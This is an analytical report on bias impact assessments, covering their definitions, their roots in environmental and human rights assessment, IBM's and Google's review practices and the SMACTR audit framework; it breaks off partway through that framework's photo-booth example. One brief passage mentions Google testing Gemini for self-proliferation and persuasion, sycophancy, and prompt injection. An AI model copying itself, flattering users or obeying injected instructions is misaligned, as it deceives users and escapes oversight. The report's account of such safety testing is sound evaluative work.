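# Bias impact assessments in AI development at IBM and Google, and the social-science methods they borrow

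## What a bias impact assessment is and what it contains

A bias impact assessment is a documented inquiry into which groups an AI system may treat unfairly, how severely, and what its developers will do about it. Developers usually carry it out while building the system or shortly before releasing it. In *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation* (Brookings, 2019), Nicol Turner Lee, Paul Resnick and Genie Barton use "bias" to mean outcomes that are systematically worse for one group when no relevant difference between groups justifies the harm. A bias impact assessment is a type of algorithmic impact assessment, which covers any effect of an automated system on people, from lost privacy to a wrongly refused benefit. IBM and Google have both promoted bias assessments, under various names, and have borrowed methods from the social sciences to carry them out.

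In a hypothetical example, a software company trains a CV-screening model on ten years of job applications to a retail chain, each labelled "hired" or "not hired", and sells the model to the chain. The model scores every new CV, and the chain's recruiters read only the top-scoring fifth. The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds the model. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people. The applicants are an affected group because the model affects them even though they don't use it.

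Say an engineer runs 10,000 old CVs through a hiring model and finds that 24 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women clear the cut-off. This is a bias test, which measures whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups. The selection-rate ratio is the share of one group that gets the favourable outcome divided by the share of the comparison group that does, which here is 15 divided by 24, or about 0.63. The engineer cannot tell from that number why the gap exists, whether the women who missed the cut-off were good candidates, or who is responsible for acting on it.

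An audit checks a system or process against a stated standard. If the chain has promised in writing to test the model every quarter, an auditor can look through the records to see whether it did. An internal audit is done by the chain's own staff, and an external audit by an outside firm. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, commissioned outside evaluations of the software that scores families for its child-welfare office. According to Brookings, the evaluators found in 2017 that error rates differed between racial groups, and the county used the findings when it rebuilt the tool.

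Published documentation is different again. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2019 as short public descriptions of a model, and IBM's FactSheets are similar. A buyer can learn from a model card what data the developer used and what gaps it measured. But the developer wrote the card before knowing who the buyer would be, so the card contains little about this chain's applicants.

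The impact assessment takes all of this as input. The people who write it have to work out what happens to a woman whose CV nobody reads, whether older or disabled applicants fare worse, and whether the chain should be using such a model at all. Then they have to make a decision and attach someone's name to it. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* cites a 2020 observation by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK that people often conflate auditing with impact assessment, although auditing is narrower and better developed. The difference matters because the retail chain could pass an audit of its quarterly testing even if the ratio were 0.63 in every quarter.

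### How bias gets into a system

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), from the US standards agency NIST, sorts AI bias into systemic, statistical and human bias.

Systemic bias arises when an institution's ordinary procedures favour some groups and hold back others. It can happen without anyone being prejudiced, as long as most people follow the existing rules. One example is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and later abandoned. According to Brookings, the engineers trained the tool on résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from white men, and compared applicants with an engineering department that was also mostly male. The software learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges and any résumé containing the word "women's", reproducing the bias in Amazon's past hiring.

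Statistical bias arises when the sample a model learns from does not represent the population it will be used on, or when the model's mathematical form is too simple for what it describes. The error is systematic, so it does not average out as random error would. If only a few dozen of the screening model's training CVs came from people who qualified abroad, the model will learn little about foreign qualifications and may score these applicants badly, whether they are strong or weak.

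Human bias comes from mental shortcuts. A recruiter who sees a score of 31 beside a name may read the CV looking for reasons to justify the score, or may stop checking the software at all. Schwartz and colleagues warn that making people aware of these habits does not enable them to control them.

A laboratory test of the scores would probably catch the foreign-qualification problem if someone compared those applicants with the rest, but it would not cover the recruiters. Schwartz and colleagues criticize current remedies for concentrating on computational causes and overlooking institutional and human ones. They also hold that nobody can reduce the risk of bias in an AI system to zero. If they are right, an assessment can end only in a judgement about how much risk remains and who accepts it, not in a certificate that the system is free of bias.

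Deleting the sex field from the CVs does not help much either, because a model can often infer sex from a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. The same is true of race, age and disability, and a postcode, for example, can be a proxy for race. All four are protected characteristics, which means that the law or a policy forbids unfair treatment based on them. In an example from Brookings, a job-matching model that never receives an applicant's gender may still score two CVs differently when only the name differs, Mary on one and Mark on the other. An experiment that presents such pairs and compares the responses is called a matched test.

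### Where the form comes from

*Assembling Accountability* (Data & Society, 2021) examines older kinds of impact assessment for lessons about the algorithmic kind. Environmental impact assessment, which in the United States dates from a 1970 federal law, the National Environmental Policy Act, already has most of the basic structure of an AI assessment. In 2014, for example, Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil, water and wildlife, rated the severity of each expected impact and suggested ways to reduce it. They also compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which had the power to refuse the permit, published the consultants' statement, took public comments and issued the permit.

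Social impact assessment is an attempt to predict how a project will change the lives of the people it affects, which a technical study can easily leave out. In Corpus Christi, Texas, the assessors of a planned highway failed to anticipate that it would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and the residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, use the case to warn that assessors often record the effects on a dominant culture but omit or misread those on everyone else.

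Privacy impact assessment brought the method inside the organisations that build and run software. US federal agencies use it to record how a new system collects, handles and protects personal information, and to check that this follows the rules. The European Union's data protection impact assessment added a duty to seek, where appropriate, the views of the people whose data is processed. Human rights impact assessment contributed a standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the practice of interviewing the people whose rights are in question. These assessments can still overlook major harms. In 2018 Facebook hired the consultancy BSR to assess its part in the violence in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya had fled. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and reported on rights such as security and privacy, but Data & Society observes that they never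 used the word "refugee".

By Data & Society's account, the forms differ a good deal in who does the work and who can act on the result:

| Form | Who writes it | When | Who can read it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Consultants whom the project's developer hires | Before the permit | Anyone | The permitting agency, and the courts |
| Privacy (US agencies) | The agency's own staff | Before launch | Anyone | No single body |
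| Data protection (EU) | Usually the organisation's own staff | Before processing starts, then continuing | The regulator on request; the public if the organisation chooses | The data protection authority, which can fine |
| Human rights | Consultants whom the company hires | Usually after the event | The public if the company chooses | The company itself |

Data & Society finds ten components in every such regime: a source of legitimacy, usually a law; an accountable actor and a forum that judges it; an event that triggers the work; a time frame; public access; public consultation; a method; assessors; impacts; and harms, with some means of redress. Impacts are listed separately from harms because an impact is something assessors define so that they can measure it, whereas a harm is what happens to a person. In a hiring algorithm, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men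 and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from the job. Assessors who begin with what is easiest to measure can report a small impact while the harm continues.

The actor and the forum matter just as much. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Data & Society treats accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences. A company that voluntarily audits itself is both actor and forum. Data & Society grants that such audits have real effects but does not consider them accountability.

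Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute at New York University, had already proposed an assessment process for public agencies that included outside review. Suppose a city wants the CV screener for hiring its clerks. Before committing to it, the city would publish a definition of "automated decision system" that covers the screener but not a spell-checker. It would give public notice of the screener's purpose and reach, assess the likely errors, bias and harm, and set out how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. Residents could then object or bring evidence during a comment period. If the city ignored a serious concern, residents could take it to an oversight body or to court. Reisman and colleagues included this right of challenge because, without oversight, agencies might treat the assessment as a formality. The city would also have to renew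 the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. They admit a weakness in the proposal, which is that outside researchers and affected communities could end up doing the checking unpaid.

The versions written for companies kept the self-assessment and dropped most of the rest. The framework in *Confronting Bias* (2021), published by the software industry's trade association, BSA, includes no public notice, no comment period and no provision for outside researchers to examine the system. Developers may tell the public about their approach if they wish, but the assessment goes to colleagues on later stages of the project and, for high-risk systems, to senior leadership. BSA keeps an appeal mechanism for people subject to consequential decisions, so a rejected applicant could contest her rejection but not the assessment, which she would probably never have seen.

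Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton knew the AI Now proposal and offered their "bias impact statement" as a self-regulatory practice. They thought AI Now's process might lack forethought before the decision, and they wrongly described its public notice as a step that follows once bias appears to have occurred. AI Now wanted notice before an agency acquired a system. Their own template includes a question about how open the company will be with internal partners, clients and customers. The question does not mention job applicants, though they do suggest an advisory council of civil society groups. Google and IBM are among the companies that give Brookings general, unrestricted support, and Brookings states that donations do not influence its findings.

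Companies have some reasonable grounds for keeping parts of an assessment private, such as protecting trade secrets and security. Reisman and colleagues doubt that these grounds justify withholding the existence of a system, its purpose or the results of the assessment. They were writing about government, but a retail chain probably wouldn't reveal a trade secret by telling applicants that a model will score them.

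### The contents, item by item

Brookings offers a page of questions for the design stage. BSA also covers development and deployment, and lists what to record at each stage. Neither calls for a full assessment of every system. BSA would exempt one that identifies fonts. Turner Lee and her co-authors, who wrote the Brookings questions, start with housing, employment, credit, criminal justice and health care, where the law already protects people, so a CV screener would qualify.

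The document begins with the system's purpose and intended use, including what problem it solves, who will use it and where, and how somebody might misuse it. The chain's recruiters will use the screener in one country to rank applicants for shop-floor jobs. Nobody may use it to decide on promotions or dismissals. The team should also write down what the model actually predicts. The screener predicts whom the chain would have hired in the past, which is a poor stand-in for who would do the job well. Social scientists would say it has weak construct validity, meaning that it doesn't capture the intended concept well, and this is a problem even before anyone compares its results for men and women.

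BSA then has the team list deployers, end users and affected individuals, and record possible benefits and harms for each. The chain saves time. Recruiters lose some discretion and may be blamed for the model's choices. Applicants might hear back sooner, or might never have a human read their CV. BSA recommends getting feedback from a diverse set of people, but suggests consulting outside experts or the communities at risk only where the company's own staff lack the necessary diversity. A team could easily convince itself that its staff are diverse enough.

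The team records where the CVs came from, who labelled them and how, what data is missing, and how the applicants in the file compare with the people who will apply in future. For the screener, it might record that the data consists of ten years of the chain's own applications, that store managers labelled them without common guidelines, and that few applicants were over 55. The team also has to justify any input that correlates closely with a protected characteristic. BSA would allow income in a credit model despite its link with gender, because income bears on repayment, but would exclude shoe size. An unbroken work history is a less clear case. Penalising gaps is likely to disadvantage women more if they take more career breaks to care for children, even though the rule looks neutral. US courts call this kind of effect disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, where a decision-maker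 treats someone worse because of the characteristic itself. The team has to debate whether to penalise gaps and record its reasons.

The obvious groups to compare are those defined by sex, race, age and disability, and by combinations of these, such as older women. Brookings would add people whom the law may not protect but who are still exposed to bias, such as applicants from poor or rural areas. Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, or may not lawfully infer it, and BSA then relies on the judgement of experts in the field. Group comparisons are poorly suited to disability. Schwartz and colleagues explain that US disability claims often concern "screen out", in which one individual loses an opportunity because of a disability. A model might score disabled applicants as highly as others on average and still reject a good candidate for a two-year work gap caused by illness.

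BSA wants developers to choose the fairness metrics for these tests at the design stage, record why they rejected the others, and have people who did not build the model review the results. Dozens of metrics exist and no system can satisfy them all, so a team that chooses after seeing the results can pick the metric that makes its system look best. Turner Lee and her co-authors add a threshold for correction. The screener's team might commit to comparing selection rates and error rates for each group, running matched pairs of CVs, and treating any ratio below a figure fixed in advance as a fault. Neither checklist includes the comparison with no project at all that environmental assessors make. Without it, the team cannot say whether 0.63 is better or worse than what the recruiters achieved without the screener.

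BSA and Brookings both want the severity of harm considered, and BSA its likelihood as well, but neither supplies a scale. BSA's factors are a starting point: the consequences for people, the setting, the type of data and the degree of human oversight. Here the recruiters see only the top fifth of applicants, so they can't catch a wrongful rejection. One lost interview may be a modest harm, but if the developer sells the same model to every large retailer in the region, the same people could lose every interview. Reisman and colleagues distinguish such harms of allocation, in which people are denied an opportunity, from harms of representation, in which a system reinforces the subordination of a group. A screener that summarised women's experience as "supporting" and men's as "leading" would cause a harm of representation even if it selected both equally. As for likelihood, the team already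 has a test showing a gap. Data & Society also cautions that a system can do harm while working exactly as specified, as a screener that perfectly reproduced the chain's old preferences would.

The developer can mitigate bias by changing the data, for instance by gathering more CVs from underrepresented applicants, by constraining the model during training so that it optimises for a fairness metric as well as accuracy, or by adjusting the outputs afterwards. BSA notes that a correction for one group can worsen outcomes for another or reduce accuracy. The screener's team might drop the penalty for career gaps, retrain on supervisors' ratings of job performance instead of past hiring decisions, and test again, including for bias in the ratings. The team must also record any risk it leaves in place and why it finds that risk acceptable. If the remaining risk is too high, senior management can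 refuse to release the model.

BSA asks who is responsible for the system's outputs, how someone can review a decision, who responds to a failure and whether the operator can safely switch the system off. Surprisingly, the Brookings template has no such questions. BSA assigns most of the responsibility to the developer if it sells every customer the same fixed model, divides it between them if the customer can retrain the model, and assigns most of it to the customer if the developer builds the model to order on the customer's own data. The screener was built to order in this way, so the chain might name its head of recruitment as the person responsible and have a contract that requires an engineer at the software company to investigate faults.

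The monitoring plan covers the period after release, when the applicants and the jobs both change. BSA wants the operator to compare incoming data with the training data, set benchmarks that trigger a review, and decide in advance when to retire the system. The chain might check selection rates by group every month and reassess the model whenever it opens a new kind of job. From ordinary monitoring, the chain will learn how the people it hired turned out, but nothing about the people the model rejected. To learn about them, its recruiters would need to regularly read a random sample of the rejected CVs.

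## What IBM and Google ask for, and what they say they do

IBM belongs to BSA, the trade association whose checklist supplied most of the items above. Jean-Marc Leclerc, who co-wrote IBM's main policy paper on AI, also chaired a BSA policy committee. Google does not appear on BSA's July 2023 list of members. Both companies have published a lot about assessing AI systems, but IBM's 2020 policy paper and Google's progress reports for 2025 and 2026 never use the phrase "bias impact assessment". IBM writes of risk assessments and of testing for bias. Google has written of AI Principles reviews, harm assessments, human rights impact assessments and, more recently, launch reviews. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Defining AI Impact Assessments; Industry Perspectives* lists a panel on AI impact assessments in general, where staff from both companies spoke.

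Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, which limits what it can establish. When IBM writes that a board reviews its AI projects, the board very probably exists, because thousands of employees would notice if it didn't. But we can't tell from a description of the board whether it has ever made a product fairer. A statement deserves more weight when it describes a sacrifice by the company, such as turning down business. A recommendation to legislators is weak evidence of a company's conduct, since the company can ask for a rule that it already meets or doesn't expect to face.

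### IBM's 2020 proposal

IBM published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Hagemann and Leclerc, in January 2020. The paper uses "precision regulation" to mean rules that vary with the risk of a particular use. Route Fifty's *IBM calls for AI standards, regulation* (2020) reported that an IBM vice-president promoted the policy a day before the company's chief executive was to speak on an AI panel in Davos.

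Under IBM's proposal, every organisation that provides or owns an AI system would begin with a quick assessment of its potential for harm, covering what the system is for, who will use it, how heavily they will rely on it and how much it does without a human. A low-risk system might need nothing more, but a high-risk one would need a detailed assessment, which the organisation would document, keep for a minimum period and make auditable. The CV screener would presumably count as high-risk, since recruiters see only the applicants it picks. But IBM sets no threshold, lists no high-risk uses and leaves the first judgement to the company, which has an obvious reason to stop at the quick assessment.

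The paper proposes bias testing as a separate duty. Everyone involved in developing or deploying a system would share responsibility for testing it before sale or deployment and again once it was in use, and for fixing any bias they found. Hagemann and Leclerc don't say which groups to compare. IBM's *Standards for protecting at-risk groups in AI bias auditing* addressed that subject in 2022.

They do divide responsibilities between providers and owners. A provider contributes research, tools or programming interfaces, and an owner trains, operates or controls the model in commercial use. In the screening example, the retail chain is an owner, and the software company is probably both, because it trained the model. Owners would have to use the system in compliance with anti-discrimination law and, in many cases, keep monitoring it after release. This makes sense insofar as the chain sees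 the applicants and the software company may not. It also suits a company that sells AI tools to other businesses, because its customers would take on much of the continuing work and legal exposure.

Under IBM's proposal, a rejected applicant would get some information. IBM wants companies to disclose the purpose of higher-risk systems, explain recommendations that could seriously affect someone, and provide details such as error analysis where appropriate. It does not ask them to publish the assessment. The detailed version has to be auditable, but IBM does not say who would audit it.

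In their paper on AI regulation, Hagemann and Leclerc think policy can encourage good bias testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", as long as companies follow agreed definitions, best practices and global standards. Governments would ask standards bodies such as NIST to develop these, help pay for testbeds in which affected communities could take part, and reward companies that certify. One possible reward is a liability safe harbour, which would give a certified company some legal protection if its system later caused harm.

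The safe harbour is the most worrying part of the proposal. Certification, like any audit, could leave the screener's gap between men and women unchanged. Hagemann and Leclerc also insist that what anti-discrimination law forbids should stay forbidden when software is involved, so a rejected applicant could presumably still bring a discrimination claim. They don't explain how the safe harbour would fit with such claims.

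IBM's paper cites survey figures to support its position. It reports that 62 per cent of Americans and 70 per cent of Europeans preferred "precision regulation", IBM's own term, but it doesn't reproduce the question. It also reports that two-thirds of Americans and nearly three-quarters of Europeans supported regulations such as risk assessments and bias tests before release. IBM, however, proposes leaving the testing largely to voluntary standards.

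The paper is also unusually hopeful. It suggests that discrimination may one day fade away, and that correcting bias in AI may be a matter of finding and fixing statistical failures in the model. Schwartz and colleagues later criticized this narrow focus on computation.

IBM has since become more supportive of legislation. Dortch and Hobson, in an IBM article on mitigating bias, call for limits on high-risk AI that would rule out its use for mass surveillance and racial discrimination, and they expect new laws to give industry clear requirements for testing and assessment. IBM still advocates precision regulation and also supports the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, as IBM had wanted. But the Act is a law written specifically for AI, and in its 2020 paper IBM had considered such a law unnecessary for bias testing.

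### IBM's reviews, products and shareholders

IBM gave its AI Ethics Board a mandate in 2019 and has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. IBM says a committee of senior executives sits above the board and helps set the company's tolerance for risk. Business-unit representatives trained in AI ethics, called "focal points", work below the board, it says. According to IBM, a focal point is the first person to assess a project and considers factors such as the type of data behind the technology, who will use it and where, and whether an unintended secondary use could do harm. The focal point deals with the risks of individual projects and forwards some to the board.

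IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* says the arrangement gets low-risk projects through faster and leaves the board free for the rest. The sorting is its weak point, because a focal point represents the business unit that wants the project to go ahead, and a project that the focal point considers low-risk may never reach anyone more independent. None of IBM's three examples requires a comparison between groups of people, either. A hiring model trained on a chain's own applications and used only by its own recruiters could look unremarkable on all three. IBM's reflections on the board's first five years are mostly about changes in the industry and name no project that the board altered or refused.

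The board also helps IBM sell its products. In IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust*, John Thomas, a vice-president who sits on the board, says its secondary role is to be an example for clients who want their own boards. Those clients can buy watsonx.governance, IBM's software for keeping track of AI systems. Futurum Group's *The Governance Gap* (2026) explains that an inventory of models is not enough, because a company needs to know which use creates which risk, which control addresses it and which metric checks that control. The Governance Graph in watsonx.governance is meant to record those links, so that if a regulator restricts a model, the company can find every application that depends on it. IBM also offers Granite Guardian, which NationSwell's *Responsible Use of AI for Social Impact* (2026) describes as a tool for detecting risks in AI use, and a free catalogue of risks, the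 AI Risk Atlas. These tools could make an assessment easier to keep up to date, provided that someone has identified the right risks to enter.

Lever, which makes recruitment software, describes a daily check of its Talent Fit tool in *Talent Fit Bias Assessment*. It uses watsonx.governance to assess the tool's recommendations for 1,000 CVs, with and without words that reveal the applicant's gender, race or military status. Few companies describe such frequent testing. But the check can only show whether those words affect the recommendations. If the tool penalised career gaps, the check would miss it, because the gaps are in both versions of the CV.

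In 2026 a shareholder proposed a resolution asking IBM for a public report on the methods it uses to eliminate bias from its models. The resolution, reproduced in PRI's *Report on AI bias at International Business Machines (IBM) Corporation*, also asked about the risk that avoiding "disparate impact" would make the outputs less accurate and less trusted. The shareholder therefore seems to have been at least as worried about too much correction as about too little. In its *Proxy Statement* (2026), IBM recommended voting against the resolution, and Boardroom Alpha records that 97.6 per cent of the votes for or against it were against.

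According to *IBM shareholder proposal demands IBM defend AI bias protocols* (2026), a CIO.com article, IBM argued that the information was already largely public in its technical reports, model cards and submissions to a Stanford transparency index. The company added that its models are small and meant for businesses, and that it gives clients tools to address bias when they train their own systems. Most of the analysts in the article thought IBM's position was reasonable, and one said the company discloses more than most vendors. However, Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group said the industry was doing everything it could to shift responsibility for bias to customers.

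His complaint is fair. If the retail chain relied on the model card for one of IBM's Granite models, nobody would have assessed the effect on its applicants. The vote is poor evidence that IBM's work is good or bad, since shareholders may have disliked the resolution's premise or followed the board.

### Google's principles and the reviews behind them

The second of the seven objectives in Google's 2018 AI Principles was to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", particularly in relation to characteristics such as race, gender, nationality, income, ability and political or religious belief. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes three levels of review. Product teams had their own specialists in user experience, privacy and safety. Above them were a central review team and committees for particular parts of the business, such as health and cloud computing. A council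 of senior executives took the hardest cases and set policy, and in 2021 it ruled that every large language model had to go through a full AI Principles review before launch. Google has also given at least one detailed account of its reviewers stopping a product because of bias.

Google Cloud's product reviews were close in substance to a bias impact assessment. Staff studied the social setting, assessed benefits and harms under each principle, discussed them live with a committee and drew up an action plan. A second committee reviewed custom projects for individual clients, and its four members, all senior executives, had to agree.

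In 2019 the product committee considered a tool for assessing creditworthiness. It concluded that a tool built with the technology and data of the time could have a disparate impact by gender, race and other characteristics, and it confirmed that conclusion in mid-2020. The deal committee turned down many proposals for custom credit models, and Google Cloud then paused all such custom work until it could mitigate the risks.

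This is better evidence than a statement of principle, because Google gave up possible revenue. But it is Google's own account, it doesn't include the data or the assessment, and it doesn't show how many doubtful projects the committees allowed.

In February 2025 Google published revised principles under three broader themes: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Unfair bias no longer has its own heading, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, still lists avoiding it among Google's current commitments in its entry *Avoiding Unfair Bias Commitment*. ConductAtlas adds that the principles give consumers no enforceable rights and no way to complain.

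According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), the core test in the new principles is that a project's likely overall benefits should substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. The 2018 list had a similar test, but it also had a separate objective about bias. That objective mattered because a product can have large total benefits while a small group does badly out of it, and a bias assessment is meant to catch such cases. Google's reviewers may well still look for them, but the central test no longer directs them to.

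### The Impact Lab

*Responsible AI at Google Research* (Smith-Loud, 2023) is Google's fullest account of how it uses social science. It describes the Impact Lab, a team of six that examined the social, economic and human rights effects of AI. The team combined data analysis with human rights standards and participatory research, in which affected people help shape the inquiry. It worked with academics in social science and the philosophy of technology, a standing panel of outside experts on equity, and an AI laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda that was studying cultural and linguistic nuances in language models.

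The handling of data shows most clearly what Smith-Loud's approach adds to ordinary engineering. Suppose an engineer finds that people in one postcode repay loans less often than those in the next. Adding the postcode to a credit model might well make it more accurate. Under Smith-Loud's approach, the engineer would first ask what produced the difference, because a correlation does not establish a cause. The difference may reflect past discrimination or some third factor. She also warns that categories such as race or postcode group together people with very different experiences, and that a model trained on them can reproduce a false picture of the whole group.

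The lab could apparently raise these questions but not act on the answers. Smith-Loud describes research, datasets, evaluation frameworks and support for other teams, including testing language models, but she mentions no power to delay a release. A team of six could have looked at only a small part of what Google makes. Google's 2025 and 2026 progress reports do not mention the Impact Lab, and it is unclear whether the lab still operates.

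### The progress reports of 2025 and 2026

The 17-page 2025 report has very little about bias. One sentence mentions neutral and inclusive design "with a goal of minimizing unfair bias". "Minimizing" is arguably more honest than "avoid", the word used in 2018, because nobody can remove bias entirely. But the goal has no number attached, so a company can hardly fail to meet it.

A case study of Gemma, Google's family of open models, mentions two academic tests of stereotyping, WinoBias and BBQ. Google writes that the results were within acceptable thresholds for its internal policies, but does not give the thresholds. Both tests concern harms of representation and could not establish whether someone would lose a job or a loan.

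Google describes its measurements as focused on safety, privacy and security. Before it launched Gemini 1.5 Pro, it tested the model for risks such as self-proliferation (the ability to spread copies of itself), offensive hacking, harm to children and persuasion. Google (2025) gave the same four examples in its report to the OECD that April.

The text of Google's *Progress Report* (2026) contains neither "bias" nor "fairness". Security has its own page and takes up much of the accounts of Gemini 3 and of AI agents in the Chrome browser. Google calls Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet". It reports that the model is less sycophantic (less prone to telling users what they want to hear), more resistant to prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and better protected against misuse for cyberattacks. Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research assessed the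 model, and the UK AI Security Institute had early access. The Gemini 3 case study contains no information on whether the model treats different groups of people alike.

The 2026 report comes closest to the subject in a passage on an AI tool that screens for diabetic eye disease. Google writes of a "commitment to equity" and gives the example of screening in rural Aboriginal communities in Australia. Bringing the tool to people who have few doctors is a worthwhile improvement in access, but the passage gives no figures on whether the tool is as accurate for Aboriginal patients as for others.

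Google may still be testing for bias despite the omission from its 16-page report. According to the foreword, this edition focuses on AI agents and frontier risks. Richardson and King (2026) also write in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* that responsible development is now fully embedded in Google's product and research work, which could include unreported bias tests. Still, the report doesn't show whether Gemini ranks men's and women's CVs differently. In its annual update five years earlier, Google explained why it had halted a whole line of business over disparate impact.

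### Who assesses, who sees the result and who can stop a release

| | IBM | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | A focal point in the business unit, then the Responsible Technology Board for projects that the focal point forwards | Testing teams and expert reviewers |
| Who sees the result | Colleagues; the public gets model cards and technical reports | Colleagues and executives; the public gets model cards and summary reports |
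| Who can stop a release | Probably the board, which has a decision-making role | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum for models; other launch forums for applications |

Google is clearer than IBM about who can stop a release, because it names the forum that approves new models. IBM writes that its board "oversees governance and decision-making" for AI, which probably includes a veto, though IBM doesn't say so explicitly. At both companies, the people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the product, and neither company describes a way for an affected person to read or contest an assessment. The evaluators Google brings in are more independent, but the risks it names for their work range from cyberattacks to harmful manipulation, and Google still decides whether to release the model. Microsoft, another BSA member, has published the impact assessment template its teams fill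 in, but not the completed assessments.

### Why companies prefer to assess themselves

Companies have a good argument for doing much of this work themselves. Selbst, a legal scholar, points out that an impact assessment needs expertise and information that only a system's creators have, so the creators will inevitably have some discretion over it. An outsider who tested the CV screener could measure the gap between men and women, but would not know that store managers had labelled the CVs without common guidelines, or that the engineers had built a fairer version and dropped it. But Selbst also thinks that companies' incentives and internal habits could easily undermine assessments that depend on their good faith.

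A company that expects some kind of rule will naturally prefer one that lets its own staff write the impact assessment. In January 2022, BSA urged the US government to encourage impact assessments before companies deploy high-risk AI. The consultancy Access Partnership and Workday, which makes personnel software, also recommended that policymakers encourage them, and noted that a federal privacy bill no longer included a requirement for third-party audits.

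IBM has a further reason, because it sells software and consulting that help companies comply. Its web page about its ethics board also advertises watsonx.governance and consulting services for the EU AI Act. The IBM Institute for Business Value, the company's research arm, also argues that investing in AI ethics is profitable. Its survey of 915 executives found that organisations that invest more in AI ethics have higher operating profits and better returns on AI. But profitable companies can also afford bigger ethics budgets, so the survey does not establish that the spending caused the higher profits.

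A commercial motive doesn't make the argument about access wrong. The argument strongly supports having insiders take part in an assessment, but only weakly supports making them its only readers or final judges. In the Wyoming gas case, the drilling company's consultants wrote the assessment, but the government published it and made the decision. An AI developer could likewise have its engineers write the assessment, then give it to an outsider with the power to object.

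## How an assessment is fitted into model development

Engineers can contribute much to an assessment only if it starts while they can still change the system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out probably the most detailed public design for fitting an assessment into product development. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, including Margaret Mitchell of the model cards paper and Jamila Smith-Loud, who later wrote about the Impact Lab. They named the design SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is any document or record the work produces.

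Raji and colleagues describe SMACTR as an internal audit that checks a product against the company's own AI principles before launch. The auditors also write a social impact assessment, and their findings can lead the company to abandon the product, so the process covers most of what a bias impact assessment does. Raji and colleagues know that critics find corporate AI principles vague, but use them because the industry has no agreed standard.

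"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" doesn't cover how a company should choose which products to audit. This is a big omission, because that choice is also the weak point of IBM's reviews. The paper acknowledges that auditing is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", whereas AI teams tend to work in short cycles and change things constantly.

The methods come partly from social science and partly from industries that have long checked dangerous products, such as aviation and medical devices.

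| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | Borrowed methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and the harm it might do | From the product team: requirements and a statement of principles. From the auditors: an ethical review and a social impact assessment | Social impact assessment (social science) |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and interview them | Stakeholder map, system overview, interview findings, first list of possible failures | Semi-structured interviews and ethnographic fieldwork (social science); failure modes and effects analysis (safety engineering) |
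| Artifact collection | Check that the records exist | From the auditors: a checklist. From the product team: model cards and datasheets | Design checklists (aviation); component datasheets (electronics) |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results and a chart of risks | Adversarial testing (computer security) |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs with the engineers | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report | Design history file (medical devices) |

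### A photo booth in five stages

To illustrate the process, Raji and colleagues invent a software consultancy, Company X, with five AI principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. A client called Happy-Go-Lucky wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles.

In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product team's documents and look for similar products elsewhere, but hardly work with the software itself. For the social impact assessment, they consider how the booth could affect people's lives, including their culture, health and rights, and then how severe any harm would be in that setting. At worst, they expect inconvenience and some customers feeling excluded. For the ethical review, Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. They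 also suggest asking reviewers for a first opinion and then asking whether they might come to regret it.

Next the auditors map the project. They hold semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares topics but also follows up on what the other person raises. Ethnographic fieldwork goes further, because the researcher also observes how members of a group work. The auditors need this information because a series of decisions that each looked sensible can still produce a harmful product. For example, one engineer might pick a convenient dataset and another a standard measure of accuracy, without anyone considering the two together. The auditors should also record what the team's metrics leave out.

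Because they interview engineers and managers rather than customers, this kind of fieldwork can show how the booth came to be built as it was, but not what it is like to stand in front of a camera that won't take a picture.

During mapping, the auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways a product could fail and the causes and consequences of each. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces the method to a US military procedure of 1949, which Ford brought into car-making in the 1970s. The list for the booth includes people who don't smile for the camera. Some autistic people express emotion differently, people in some cultures consider a smile out of place in a formal picture, and some customers want a serious portrait. The booth would exclude all of them even if the model classified every face correctly.

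In the third stage, the auditors go through a checklist of the records they expect to find. If a record is missing, they can have the product team write it or write it themselves. Raji and colleagues recommend open questions over yes-or-no ones, which people can tick without thinking. The auditors learn from the model card that somebody could misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. They learn from the datasheet about CelebA, the collection of 202,599 face images the team used to build the detector.

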